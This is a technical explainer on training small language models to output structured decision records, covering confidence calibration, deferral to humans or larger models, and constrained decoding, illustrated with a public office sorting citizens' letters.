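# Training a small language model to state its options, choice and confidence, and to defer to a stronger model or a human

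## What the model is asked to write, and how it is judged

Language models usually answer in free text, so a program that acts on the answer must first extract the decision. A developer can instead train the model to return a decision record, a short structured output with four parts: the options the model considered, the one it chose, the probability that this choice is right, and a mark showing whether a stronger model or a human should decide the case. These records matter most for small language models, here those of up to about 14 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers. Small models are cheap and keep data within the organisation, but they make more mistakes than large models, so much of their usefulness depends on how far a reader can trust the record. The subject combines an old problem in pattern recognition, deciding when a classifier should abstain,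 with the newer problem of determining whether a language model's account of its own decision is true.

Take a public office with four units: housing, benefits, local tax and permits. A small model reads each arriving letter and sends it to one of the four or marks it "none of these", and it may also defer. A tenant writes that her husband has moved out, that she struggles with the rent, and that she would like to know whether her tax bill will go down. The model returns:

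```json
{
  "options": [
    {"unit": "local tax", "reason": "asks if the bill falls with one adult"},
    {"unit": "benefits",  "reason": "says she struggles with the rent"}
  ],
  "choice": "local tax",
  "confidence": 0.6,
  "defer": true
}
```

The mail system needs only the choice, which must be one of five fixed values so that a program can act on it and later compare it with the right answer. What counts as right must be settled beforehand, and here it is the unit that ends up dealing with the letter. The options help the clerk who receives a deferred letter, because she starts from two units instead of four. They also help whoever investigates a mistake, since failing to list the right unit is a different fault from listing it but not choosing it. The confidence is a claim about frequency, so about six in ten of the choices to which the model gives 0.6 should be right. This office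 acts on the model's choice only at 0.8 or above, so the last field marks the letter for deferral. The model still writes a choice, which lets the office check afterwards whether deferral was necessary.

Answering "none of these" differs from deferring because it is an answer, and the model can be confident in it. A letter that asks the office to find a lost dog belongs to no unit, and a model can correctly say so with 0.95 confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to predict, distinguishes two reasons for deferring. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right label from the input, as with the tenant's letter, which two units could claim. The second is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A letter in a language missing from the training data is novel,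 but it may well belong to permits, in which case "none of these" would be wrong. Novelty is also harder to detect. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a classifier that learns only how inputs map to labels has no information about how usual an input is, so its confidence need not drop when it receives an unfamiliar letter.

### Why a small model needs to defer

Organisations run small models on private infrastructure when data are confidential, on devices without a connection, and in pipelines where calling a large model for every query would be too expensive. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, observes that small models are weakest in these settings. He tested eleven open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. All ran on one MacBook Air, and the slowest averaged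 2.55 seconds a question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model got 91.8% right and the smallest 33.7%. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers draw on common misconceptions, the same two models got 78.5% and 22.4%. The smaller model's score was slightly below what guessing would achieve.

Few offices would let a model with a 20% error rate sort all their post. They might let it sort the part it gets right, if they could identify that part. The model's stated confidence and its deferrals are together meant to make this possible.

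Privacy limits where deferred letters can go. If the fallback (the stronger model or human that receives them) is a commercial model on someone else's servers, every deferral sends a citizen's letter outside the office, and the hardest letters may well be the most personal. An office that chose a small model for confidentiality needs its fallback to be a clerk or a larger model running on its own machines.

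### Deferral against abstention, refusal and routing

Abstention means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. Much of the older literature covers only this step. For example, Hendrickx and colleagues define a model with a reject option as one that returns either a prediction or a rejection symbol, without specifying what happens after a rejection. Deferral means passing the case to a fallback, which then decides it. The difference affects the evaluation because the fallback also costs money and makes mistakes.

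A refusal on policy grounds depends on what the text contains, not on whether the model would get the answer right. A letter that threatens a housing officer may be very easy to sort, but a model with safety training may still refuse to sort it. Refusals and uncertain answers can both be sent to the same person for review. Shen never tried to extract an answer from a refusal, and his deployment rule defers every response from which the parser can recover nothing. That is a safe default for the threatening letter, but if an office logs refusals as deferrals, the model will look uncertain. If the office later trains the model on that log, it will teach the model to doubt itself on easy letters.

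Routing happens before the small model has tried the task. A separate program reads the letter and picks the model that will handle it. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Model Cascades* that several such routers depend only on the input prompt and cannot use the model's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues call the general design a separated rejector. It works in front of any model and avoids running the model on cases it will not decide. It handles novel inputs well because it can recognise them by comparing them with the training data, but it handles ambiguous inputs poorly because it would have to predict the model's errors without seeing its output.

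The deferral in a decision record comes after the attempt. A program can set it by comparing the confidence with a cutoff (the survey calls this a dependent rejector), or the model can learn to output it (an integrated rejector). A cutoff is easy to add to a trained model and to adjust, but it works well only if the confidence is reliable. An integrated rejector can influence the model's predictions during training, but it must be retrained when the penalties for errors or deferrals change.

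### Ten letters, six measures

Suppose the office checks ten of the model's decisions. The model gave five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those were right. It gave the other five a confidence of 0.6, and three of those were right.

Accuracy is the share of right choices, here 7 out of 10, and it ignores the confidence altogether.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, define it as the condition that, among answers given probability p, the share of right ones is p. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share right and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in the bin:

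ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The five letters at 0.9 were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1. The five at 0.6 were right 60% of the time, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the letters, so the ECE is 0.05. With only ten letters, one more error among those at 0.9 would have tripled the ECE to 0.15. The ECE also depends on the binning. Shen uses ten bins of equal width, while Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin and average the gaps, so the two studies' calibration errors are not directly comparable.

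The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right choice scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten letters add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.05, so their Brier score is 0.205. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability.

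AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence ranks right decisions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right decision has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, seven right and three wrong decisions make 21 pairs. If the right decision has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 3, the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

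Coverage is the share of cases that the small model decides itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. At a cutoff of 0.8, the model decides only the five letters where its confidence is 0.9, so coverage is 50%. It gets one of the five wrong, so risk is 20%. If it had decided all ten letters, risk would have been 30%.

The model would have sorted three of the other five letters correctly, so giving them to a clerk improves the result only if the clerk gets more than three right on average. A clerk who gets 95% of such letters right brings the expected total to 8.75 out of ten, against 7 for the model alone. If the clerk is tired or badly briefed and gets only half of them right, the expected total is 6.5, so the office pays the clerk and gets a worse result than the model alone would have given.

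Now keep the ten choices as they are and change only the numbers that the model attaches to them.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 20% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 | 20% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.279 | 0.62 | 20% |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | no cutoff reaches it |

The model that gives 0.7 to everything is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, since any cutoff keeps all ten letters or none. The overconfident model that gives 0.99 and 0.95 can defer as well as the model in the first row if the cutoff is between those two values. Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. The Brier score combines them. Compared with the constant forecast's score of 0.21, the first-row model's score improves by 0.01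 because it separates the two groups and worsens by 0.005 because it gives 0.9 where the true rate was 0.8.

Calibration lets a user choose a confidence cutoff directly from the scores, without labelled examples. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes an image classifier that gives 0.9 confidence to half of its images and is right on 80% of them, and gives 0.7 to the other half and is right on 20%. A user who wants 80% accuracy and trusts these scores will accept every image, because the average confidence is 0.8, but will get only 50% accuracy. A user with some labelled images can find that a cutoff of 0.8 gives 80% accuracy. So an office that can check a sample of letters can use a badly calibrated model if it gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right, whereas a calibrated model that doesn't rank its answers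 this way is of very little use to it.

The literature has confused calibration with discrimination for some time. According to the ICLR Blogposts essay, papers from the 1980s treated calibration as a property of a set of forecasts, and already noted that a forecaster who always quotes the base rate is calibrated but useless. The essay attributes the confusion largely to an influential paper by Guo and colleagues on modern neural networks. That paper motivated calibration with the example of a diagnostic system handing a single patient over to a doctor, a task that needs discrimination.

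Small models can have a low ECE even when their confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In Shen's results, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly with an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was only 0.509. After a fitted correction to its stated confidence, the smallest Qwen2.5 model reached an ECE of 0.022 on the same questions while getting two thirds of them wrong. Across all 22 pairings of model and question set, the AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every pairing, whatever the accuracy, so the larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the confidence they stated. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and were not trained for this task, and newer ones may do better. The results are still a good reason to measure AUROC before relying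 on any confidence field.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option dates back at least to Chow (1957), which treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to the various errors, to rejection and to correct recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave the optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between error rate and reject rate. The rule accepts the most probable class if its probability reaches a cutoff, and otherwise rejects the input. The cutoff follows from the weights given to errors and rejections. If the probabilities are the true ones, no cutoff rule does better, and the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone, without labels.

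The condition is hard to meet. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant error. They proposed a separate cutoff for each class instead. In the letter office, for example, benefits could have a stricter cutoff than permits if the model is overconfident about benefits.

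Chow's rule also does not depend on who receives the rejected case. The model may be unsure of a letter that the clerk finds just as hard, and deferring it then gains nothing. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, trains the deferral policy and the predictor together for a particular human expert, so the policy can reflect where that expert is better. Shen notes that this requires labels from the expert and retraining.

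Model cascades apply the same idea to computing costs. The small model runs on every input, and a large model runs only on those the small one defers. Gupta and colleagues write the average cost as c₁ + D × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large models and D is the share deferred. If the large model costs 20 times as much and receives 30% of the cases, the cascade costs 7 units per case, against 20 for using the large model alone. Gupta and colleagues report that, for classification, Chow's rule on the small model's own probability is remarkably hard to beat. For free text, however, the rule defers long answers regardless of quality, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens (the word pieces a model writes) and so falls with length. Averaging over the length overcorrects and defers short answers. The form of the decision record helps here, because choosing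 among five fixed values is classification. A typed decision model goes furthest, since it writes no text and returns only probabilities over the options supplied with a request.

The other approach is to have the model write its confidence. Lin and colleagues say their model was the first to state calibrated confidence about its own answers in natural language. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its success rate on that type of question, and then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the probability the model assigned to its own answer and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the model's own probability did best, at 0.104, against 0.155 for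 the stated confidence and 0.153 for the constant. A model can therefore learn to write a meaningful confidence, which may or may not be more accurate than one computed from its internal scores. Lin and colleagues also tried models of around 7 billion parameters, but dropped them because their arithmetic was so bad that a confidence of 0% on every question would have been reasonably calibrated.

### Right about the world, right about the model

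Lin and colleagues also noted that a model could be well calibrated without being honest, which no calibration score can detect. They call a model honest if it can put into words everything that it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. A model could instead be calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. They thought this unlikely in their own case, because the calibration carried over to unfamiliar questions and simple cues such as the size of the numbers did not account for it. Their training labels could still produce calibration without honesty. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence, because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model that learned such labels perfectly would give its success rate on this kind of question as its confidence, which is accurate on average over many questions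 but misstates how secure this particular answer is.

The same doubt applies to the rest of the record. Suppose the model sent the tenant's letter to local tax because there was a tax reference number at the top, and would have done so whatever she had written below it. The record would still list two options and give the same sensible reasons. None of the six measures would change, because they use only the choice, the confidence and the right answer.

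Every test of a decision record therefore checks one of two things. The first is whether the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, which testers can establish with enough labelled cases. The second is faithfulness, meaning whether the options, reasons and confidence in the record are the ones that produced the choice. To test faithfulness, a tester has to intervene, for instance by deleting the reference number and seeing whether the choice changes. The office needs only the first kind of test to set its cutoff, but the clerk who opens the tenant's deferred letter and reads "asks if the bill falls with one adult" is relying on the record being faithful.

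## Choosing the fields, their order and the form of the deferral

The tenant's record has four fields. Before training, a developer has to decide what each field may contain, the order in which the model writes them, and which ones the office's software may overrule. These decisions are hard to change later because every training example has to follow them.

### Which options, and how many

The letter office knows its possible answers in advance, so it can supply them with every request. A model that generates its own options can propose one nobody had thought of, which helps in deciding how to handle a complicated case. But it may also list the same option twice in different words, such as "forward to benefits" and "ask the benefits team to reply". The probability is then split between the two, and neither looks likely. The tenant's record combines the two designs, with the office supplying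 five values and the model listing the ones it rates as plausible.

A supplied list needs a "none of these" option because models tend to pick something even when nothing fits. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions, told models that there might be no valid option, and set a penalty for picking an invalid one. The models still picked one in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. GPT-4.1-nano did so in 45.5% of cases even on questions it had reliably answered correctly when the right option was there. In a similar test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Qwen models answered 90 to 100% of the questions that no longer had a right answer. Adding "none of these" to the list is not enough by itself. Fine-tuning in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) brought accuracy with this option to only 57.7%, so the office will need many training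 examples where nothing on the list fits, such as the lost-dog letters.

One to three options is a sensible number for the office. If the model must always list two, it will invent an alternative when the answer is obvious, and the clerk can't tell it from a real one. If it must list all five, the list doesn't narrow her choice. A model may also stop at the required minimum, and a required field guarantees only that it will contain some text. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters a task that needed two function calls, a web search and an email, under a schema that required at least one. The smallest model wrote only the search. A 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

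The model could also write a probability for each option, such as 0.6 for local tax, 0.35 for benefits and 0.05 for the rest. The clerk would then see how close the second choice was. However, the numbers would have to add up to 1, which a JSON schema cannot enforce, and the office would have to test the calibration of each. To apply a cutoff, the office needs only the number for the chosen option. A developer who wants the whole distribution can compute it from the model's internal scores, or use a typed decision model, which writes no text.

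### What comes before what

Most language models write from left to right, and each token depends only on the request and the tokens already written. Options written after the choice therefore cannot have informed it.

The order of the fields is easy to get wrong by accident. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) asked models to join the last letters of four names and to return a reason and an answer. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every response, so it answered without working through the problem first. Others put the answer first deliberately. The company .txt, which develops software for structured output, publishes a template in which the model writes a label, then evidence, a summary and a confidence. The company says the template gives the accuracy benefits of reasoning, but the label is already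 fixed when the model writes the evidence, so the evidence can inform only the summary and the confidence.

Writing the options first allows them to influence the choice but does not prove that they did. The model may have settled on local tax while reading the letter and then written two reasons that played no part in the decision. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a fine-tuned image-and-text model called LLaVA reached the right answer whether it wrote its rationale first or last, and its rationales still partly disagreed with the answer. The order of the fields also means less when a model writes hidden reasoning before the record, because the options may then summarise a decision already made there. The same applies to diffusion language models, which don't generate strictly from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order*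 (2026) treats them as a case where the order of the output need not reflect the order of the reasoning.

The order of the units within the list also matters. In the tenant's record, the chosen unit came first. If every training example does the same, the model effectively makes its choice when it writes the first unit's name, and the rest of the record has no influence on it. The office can avoid this by always listing units in the same order (housing, benefits, local tax, permits, none of these). In the tenant's record, benefits would then come before local tax.

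Confidence belongs after the choice. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities, which for the letter office are:

P(right | letter) and P(right | letter, options, choice)

A model that writes its confidence first can only estimate the left-hand one, which depends on the question but not on the chosen answer. Suppose the model sorts 70% of letters about money correctly. Before it chooses a category, 0.7 is a fair forecast for each letter. Once it has chosen local tax, it can give 0.9 to a letter that only mentions a tax bill and 0.5 to one that also mentions rent, which allows a confidence cutoff to separate them.

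In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after answering was better calibrated than confidence stated before, and better at predicting which answers were right, in nearly all settings. The gains, measured on 1,800 samples per domain, were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Altering the model's internal state just before the answer did not change the confidence it then stated. The internal signal that did affect the stated confidence appeared just after the answer.

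### Writing the confidence

The model can state its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, a decimal, a verbal class or a special token. Integers are short, but a bare "1" could mean 1% or certainty unless the schema fixes the range. Some tokenisers treat "85" as one token, while others split it into two, which makes the model choose the eighties before it chooses the second digit.

Verbal confidence classes need a fixed translation into numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), with "Likely" standing for 0.6–0.7. A clerk who sees only the word "likely" may well take it to mean a different probability. With such classes, the office can place its cutoff only at the boundary between two classes.

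A special token is a new vocabulary item that stands for one level of confidence. The model states its confidence in a single step, so it is easy to read the probabilities of all the levels at once. But a new token has no learned meaning until the model is trained on it, and every program that handles the output has to support it.

The number of levels probably matters more than the notation. If the office has 500 checked letters, a scale of 100 levels leaves five letters per level on average, too few to tell whether answers given at 0.83 are right 83% of the time. Ten levels leave fifty letters each. The levels need not be evenly spaced. With five possible answers whose probabilities add up to 1, the most probable one has at least 0.2, so a model that picks the most probable answer never needs a lower level. The office can use the spare levels near the top, where a cutoff for risky letters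 would lie. The scale would then be 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, followed by 0.95 and 0.99.

### Three ways to write a deferral

Some designs make deferral one of the values of the choice. In an example from OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model judges whether a security policy covers a question and answers "yes", "no" or "needs review". This format is compact and stops the model from both choosing and deferring, but it loses the model's best guess when the model defers, and the office wanted that guess for later checks. The confidence also becomes unclear, because 0.95 next to "needs review" may or may not mean that the model is 95% sure that someone should look.

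Models may also overuse such an option or avoid it, depending on the task and the wording. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true/false questions cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, because models answered "Unknown" to many questions they had previously answered correctly. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) found the opposite problem in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which picked options one at a time until they chose to stop. They stopped more accurately when the stopping option was "None of the above" than when it was "I don't know", and with "I don't know" they tended to keep picking wrong options.

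A separate field for deferral keeps the model's guess, but it allows combinations that look contradictory. The model can state a confidence of 0.3 and not defer, which makes sense only if errors do little harm or the stronger model or human would do no better. It can also state 0.95 and defer, which is legitimate in two situations.

Deferring at a confidence of 0.95 can make sense in two situations. The first is when the stakes are high. If a misdirected letter costs the office five times as much as a clerk's time to sort it, and the clerk always gets it right, deferring has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × 5 > 1, where p is the model's confidence. This means deferring below 0.8. For a letter about an eviction tomorrow, a mistake might cost 100 times as much as the clerk's time. At 0.95, the expected cost of acting is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, against 1 for asking the clerk. The second situation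 is when the model lacks the authority to decide. It can be almost certain that an appeal against a refused flat belongs to housing, while the office's rules require a person to decide where appeals go. Outside these situations, 0.95 with "defer" suggests that the confidence or the deferral is wrong.

The third form is a rule outside the model that defers when the model's stated confidence falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is easy to adjust, and the decision to defer can't contradict the confidence. But the rule can't recognize an appeal, because the confidence number contains no information about authority or stakes.

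Developers can combine these forms. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) trains a small encoder to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). Adjustable cutoffs outside the model also change weak YES and NO answers to TBD. The log stores the model's probabilities, the current cutoff and the final result, so a reviewer can tell whether the model or the cutoff caused a deferral. The letter office can combine the other two forms, using an outside rule to defer when confidence is low and a separate field for reasons to defer that the confidence can't express.

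### Who should receive the case

Chandrasekaran lists human review, a policy engine and collecting more evidence as possible next steps for a TBD case, but a program cannot choose among them from the single label. The office needs the reason for the deferral, because the right next step depends on it.

| Reason | Example | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | the tenant's letter, which two units could claim | the sorting clerk |
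| Unclear request | "Please send me the form" | the sender, with a question back |
| Not entitled | an appeal, or an eviction within days | an officer with the authority to decide |

A larger model could take the uncertain cases but not the other two, because it can't determine which form the sender wants, and being more accurate doesn't give it authority.

The model should write the reason for deferring, and the program can then look up the recipient in a table like this one. If the model wrote both, the two could conflict, and the office would have to retrain the model whenever staff changed. The office also needs a written list of the letters that only a person may decide. The cutoff gives no protection when the model fails to recognize one of these letters, so the program should also run a simple search for words such as "appeal" and "eviction".

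### Forcing the record into shape

A small model will sometimes leave out a bracket or invent a sixth unit. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this while the model is writing. Software first turns the schema into a set of states, each with the tokens that may come next. Then, for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.
2. The decoder looks up which tokens can continue a valid record from the current state.
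3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token from what remains and moves to the next state.

Suppose the model has just opened the choice field and gives a probability of 0.45 to the token that begins "local tax", 0.30 to "benefits", 0.20 to "council", and 0.05 to other words that the schema doesn't allow. The decoder also removes "council", because "council tax" is not one of the five permitted values. The remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.75, and dividing by Z gives 0.60 for local tax and 0.40 for benefits. "Council" was probably the start of another name for local tax, but two fifths of its 0.20 in effect went to benefits, because the decoder scales up all the permitted tokens by the same factor.

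Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the probability of a complete valid answer y under the mask as

P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so masking never makes a valid answer less probable. But it can change which valid answer is the most probable. If one record has probability 0.20 and the mask removes nothing along its path, it stays at 0.20. Another with 0.15 rises to 0.30 if the mask removes half the probability at one step.

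The method guarantees that a finished record parses, has the required fields and contains only permitted values. The model can still reach its length limit before it finishes the record. The method also enforces only what the schema specifies. OpenAI's example schema defines the answer field as a string, so it would accept "maybe" as an answer.

### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

Tam and colleagues started the argument over whether requiring structured output makes a model less accurate. In their tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 75.1% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in plain text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

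In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt that the prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When he used the same prompt with and without constraints, again with Llama 3, he got 77% with them and 73% without on the last-letter task. Kurt's employer has a commercial interest in that result, although he published the code. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo found the rebuttal compelling but still held that structure can hurt performance.

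Later experiments separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran six open-weight models on the same prompts with and without the mask. Requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues tested models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards and found that, with matched prompts, constrained output did at least as well as free output. Most of the gain came from ruling out invalid answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters. The office's list of five values rules out invalid answers in the same way.

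The evidence against constraints is strongest for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared JSON requested by prompt with JSON enforced by a mask in three models of under 3 billion parameters. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of that loss comes from counting right answers that the unmasked models gave in invalid JSON. When only outputs that a program could use are counted, the share falls from 12.0% to 11.0%.

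Ray's calendar test is harder to dismiss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar entries, and all its output was valid with or without the mask. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Nguyen and colleagues' formula doesn't rule out this drop, because it treats the right answer as one exact string. The same entry can be written with different spacing or field order, and a mask that permits only one layout may make the model write a token sequence it would rarely have produced otherwise.

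A long schema can also lower accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60% in free text, 51% in a light JSON mode and 34% with a 1,774-character description of the fields it had to fill in. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost almost no accuracy with the long description. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near its limits.

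Sorting letters is closer to the tasks on which constraints helped. In Chavan's 14 tasks, which were mostly about extracting and formatting information, a mask raised the content accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 0.771 to 0.986. How much a mask slows generation depends on the software. With the faster of Chavan's two decoders, the slowdown was under 4%, whereas in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an optimised prompt. The office should use a mask with a short schema. It should also run the same prompt with and without the mask on a few hundred checked letters, and count the usable records with the right choice.

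If the mask reduces accuracy, Ray advises letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final output. Fan found that this recovered 80 to 87% of the loss in the two weakest models. But the model may then make its choice in the free text, in which case the options in the decision record are a summary written afterwards. An office that uses this method should store the free text with the record.

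### A schema for the letter office

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "options": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "maxItems": 3,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "unit": {"enum": ["housing", "benefits", "local tax",
                            "permits", "none of these"]},
          "reason": {"type": "string", "minLength": 10, "maxLength": 80}
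        },
        "required": ["unit", "reason"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "choice": {"enum": ["housing", "benefits", "local tax",
                        "permits", "none of these"]},
    "confidence": {"enum": [0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6,
                            0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99]},
    "defer": {"enum": ["no", "unsure", "unclear request", "not entitled"]}
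  },
  "required": ["options", "choice", "confidence", "defer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The deferral field now holds the reason instead of true or false, so the two can't disagree. After the model has written these four fields, the program adds the recipient and the cutoff in force. For an appeal, the office would store:

```json
{
  "options": [
    {"unit": "housing", "reason": "appeals against a refused flat"}
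  ],
  "choice": "housing",
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "defer": "not entitled",
  "recipient": "appeals officer",
  "cutoff": 0.8
}
```

The program also has to check what the schema can't express:

- The choice must be one of the listed options. If it isn't, the model has chosen a unit that it gave no reason for.
- No unit may appear twice, and the units must follow the office's fixed order.
- The four fields must appear in the raw text in the order shown. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so an ordinary parser will accept a record that puts the choice first.
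- If the confidence is below the cutoff and the model wrote "no", the program changes the field to "unsure" and logs the change. This is not a model error, since the office may have raised the cutoff after training.
- If the model wrote "unsure" at or above the cutoff, the letter still goes to the clerk. The program counts these cases, because a growing number means that the confidence and the deferral have drifted apart.
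- "Unclear request" and "not entitled" stand at any confidence.
- A record that is cut short or breaks one of the first three rules goes to the clerk as a format failure. The office logs it separately from deferrals, for the same reason as refusals.

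## Reading the choice and confidence from probabilities instead of generated text

The office's program needs most of those checks because the model writes its record as text. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a score for every token that could come next. A program can instead take the scores of the allowed answers and convert them into probabilities without having the model write any text, so the output can't lack a bracket or name a sixth unit. The most probable unit is the choice, and its probability is called the read-out confidence, to distinguish it from the stated confidence that a model writes.

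The conversion uses a function called the softmax. It raises e to the power of each score s and divides by the sum over all the options:

p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Suppose a model gives the office's four units these scores for the tenant's letter. The third column adds up to 33.43.

| Unit | Score s | exp(s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| local tax | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.60 |
| benefits | 2.4 | 11.02 | 0.33 |
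| housing | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| permits | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

At the office's cutoff of 0.8, the letter still goes to the clerk, and her screen can show that "benefits" was a fairly close second.

The softmax uses only the differences between scores. If all four were lower by 10, the probabilities would be the same. One unit could therefore get a probability of 0.60 even for a letter about a lost dog, which suits none of them. So the list needs a "none of these" option with its own score. If that option scored 1.0 for the tenant's letter, it would get a probability of 0.08, and local tax would fall to 0.56.

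### Where the scores come from

Typed decision models return only such probabilities. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed early work on these models and found three ways to score each option.

The simplest method uses a decoder, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right. The prompt labels the options A to D, and the program reads the probabilities of those four letters at the position where the answer would start. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) takes the valid letters among the 20 most probable next tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Reading letters takes a single step, but it can make the model less accurate. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) found that replacing the original labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

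A program can score the full names instead, but most names take several tokens. The probability of "local tax" is the probability of "local" times the probability of "tax" after "local". If the model puts most of the probability after "local" on "council", the product is small, even though "local" already identifies the unit because no other unit's name starts with it. Cook and Song propose scoring only the tokens at which the allowed names diverge. On their three largest label sets, this removed 88 to 96% of the decoding steps and ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as scoring every token did.

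Both versions fail if the model would not have started its response with a label. Cook and Song found models that started with a bullet point or "Answer:" instead. Every label then has a tiny probability at the first position, and rescaling magnifies differences that may mean little. For JSON output, they supplied the beginning of the record, up to where the label had to follow. An office that reads scores from a decoder should do the same.

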